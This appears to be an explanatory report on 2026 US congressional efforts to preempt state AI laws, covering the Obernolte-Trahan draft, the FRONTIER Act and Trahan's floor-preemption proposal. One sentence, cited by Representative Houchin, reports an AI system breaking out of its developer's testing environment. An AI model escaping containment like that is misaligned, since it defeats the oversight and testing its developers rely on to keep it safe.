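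Blackburn is stronger evidence than Allen because she has a vote in the Senate. She welcomed the framework but still presented her own 291-page bill as the solution. Paul Weiss' *The Race to Regulate AI in America* gives the bill's full name, which includes the words "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos", so Blackburn, who had helped to remove the moratorium, was not against national rules as such. Cruz sided with the White House. Whittemore's point is less clear-cut, though, because even if every Republican senator voted for it, an ordinary bill needed seven votes from outside the party, plus one more for each Republican who defected. The White House therefore had to win over Democrats like Gottheimer whatever the right did.

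### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill intended as such a bargain. They called it the Great American AI Act and asked for comments before introducing it, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The 269-page draft covered the most advanced AI models, the workforce, cybersecurity and research.

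The draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The ten-year moratorium would also have covered the use of AI. Under the draft, a state rule on how employers use hiring software would probably have survived, while a rule on how developers test their models would not have. Unlike the moratorium, the draft contained federal duties for developers, including audits and transparency, which DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes.

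The consumer group Public Citizen called the Obernolte-Trahan bill "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating". Its *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) objected that the bill left oversight largely to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections. The claim that Big Tech was celebrating was too sweeping, since industry groups also opposed the draft, as did civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). A safety group told Roll Call that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By late June it still lacked the support of either chamber's leadership, according to the *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026).

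Obernolte and Trahan reworked part of the draft over seven weeks and narrowed its preemption, according to a statement published by Capitol Releases. They introduced the result on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill requiring audits and transparency reports. The largest developers would have to publish their safety frameworks, let independent auditors check them and report serious incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. That official would take on work that the White House framework would leave to existing regulators. In a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Representative Houchin, who supports the bill, cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

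As introduced, the bill would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about risks, outside audits or incident reporting. It would exempt rules for the businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors, state procurement and generally applicable law. Experts agree very little on what "generally applicable" means for AI, as LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* points out, so courts might have to decide which laws survive.

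On 19 November Trahan proposed a larger change, which Broadband Breakfast reports under the name "floor preemption". Federal law would override state laws only where they were less protective. For example, if the federal law gave developers fifteen days to report an incident, a state could still require a report within three, a new deadline that the July version would block. This addresses the fear that preemption will remove protections, but it would leave companies with a patchwork of state laws.

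Whittemore's *Why the Data Center Fight Has Little to Do With AI* (2026), an episode of The AI Daily Brief, came out on 5 August, less than two weeks after the FRONTIER Act. According to a published summary, he argued that the backlash against data centres came from distrust of technology magnates and people's sense that they had no say. The summary also lists security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic and a White House plan for safety testing among the episode's subjects, but not the FRONTIER Act or preemption.

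In early December 2026 Congress had still not passed a law preempting state AI rules. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect differing state laws to continue but think a federal standard is possible. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the new Congress begins, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* that Trump could veto whatever the Democrats pass, and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers. A federal floor that leaves stricter state laws in force would be hard to reconcile with the single standard Trump has demanded since November 2025.
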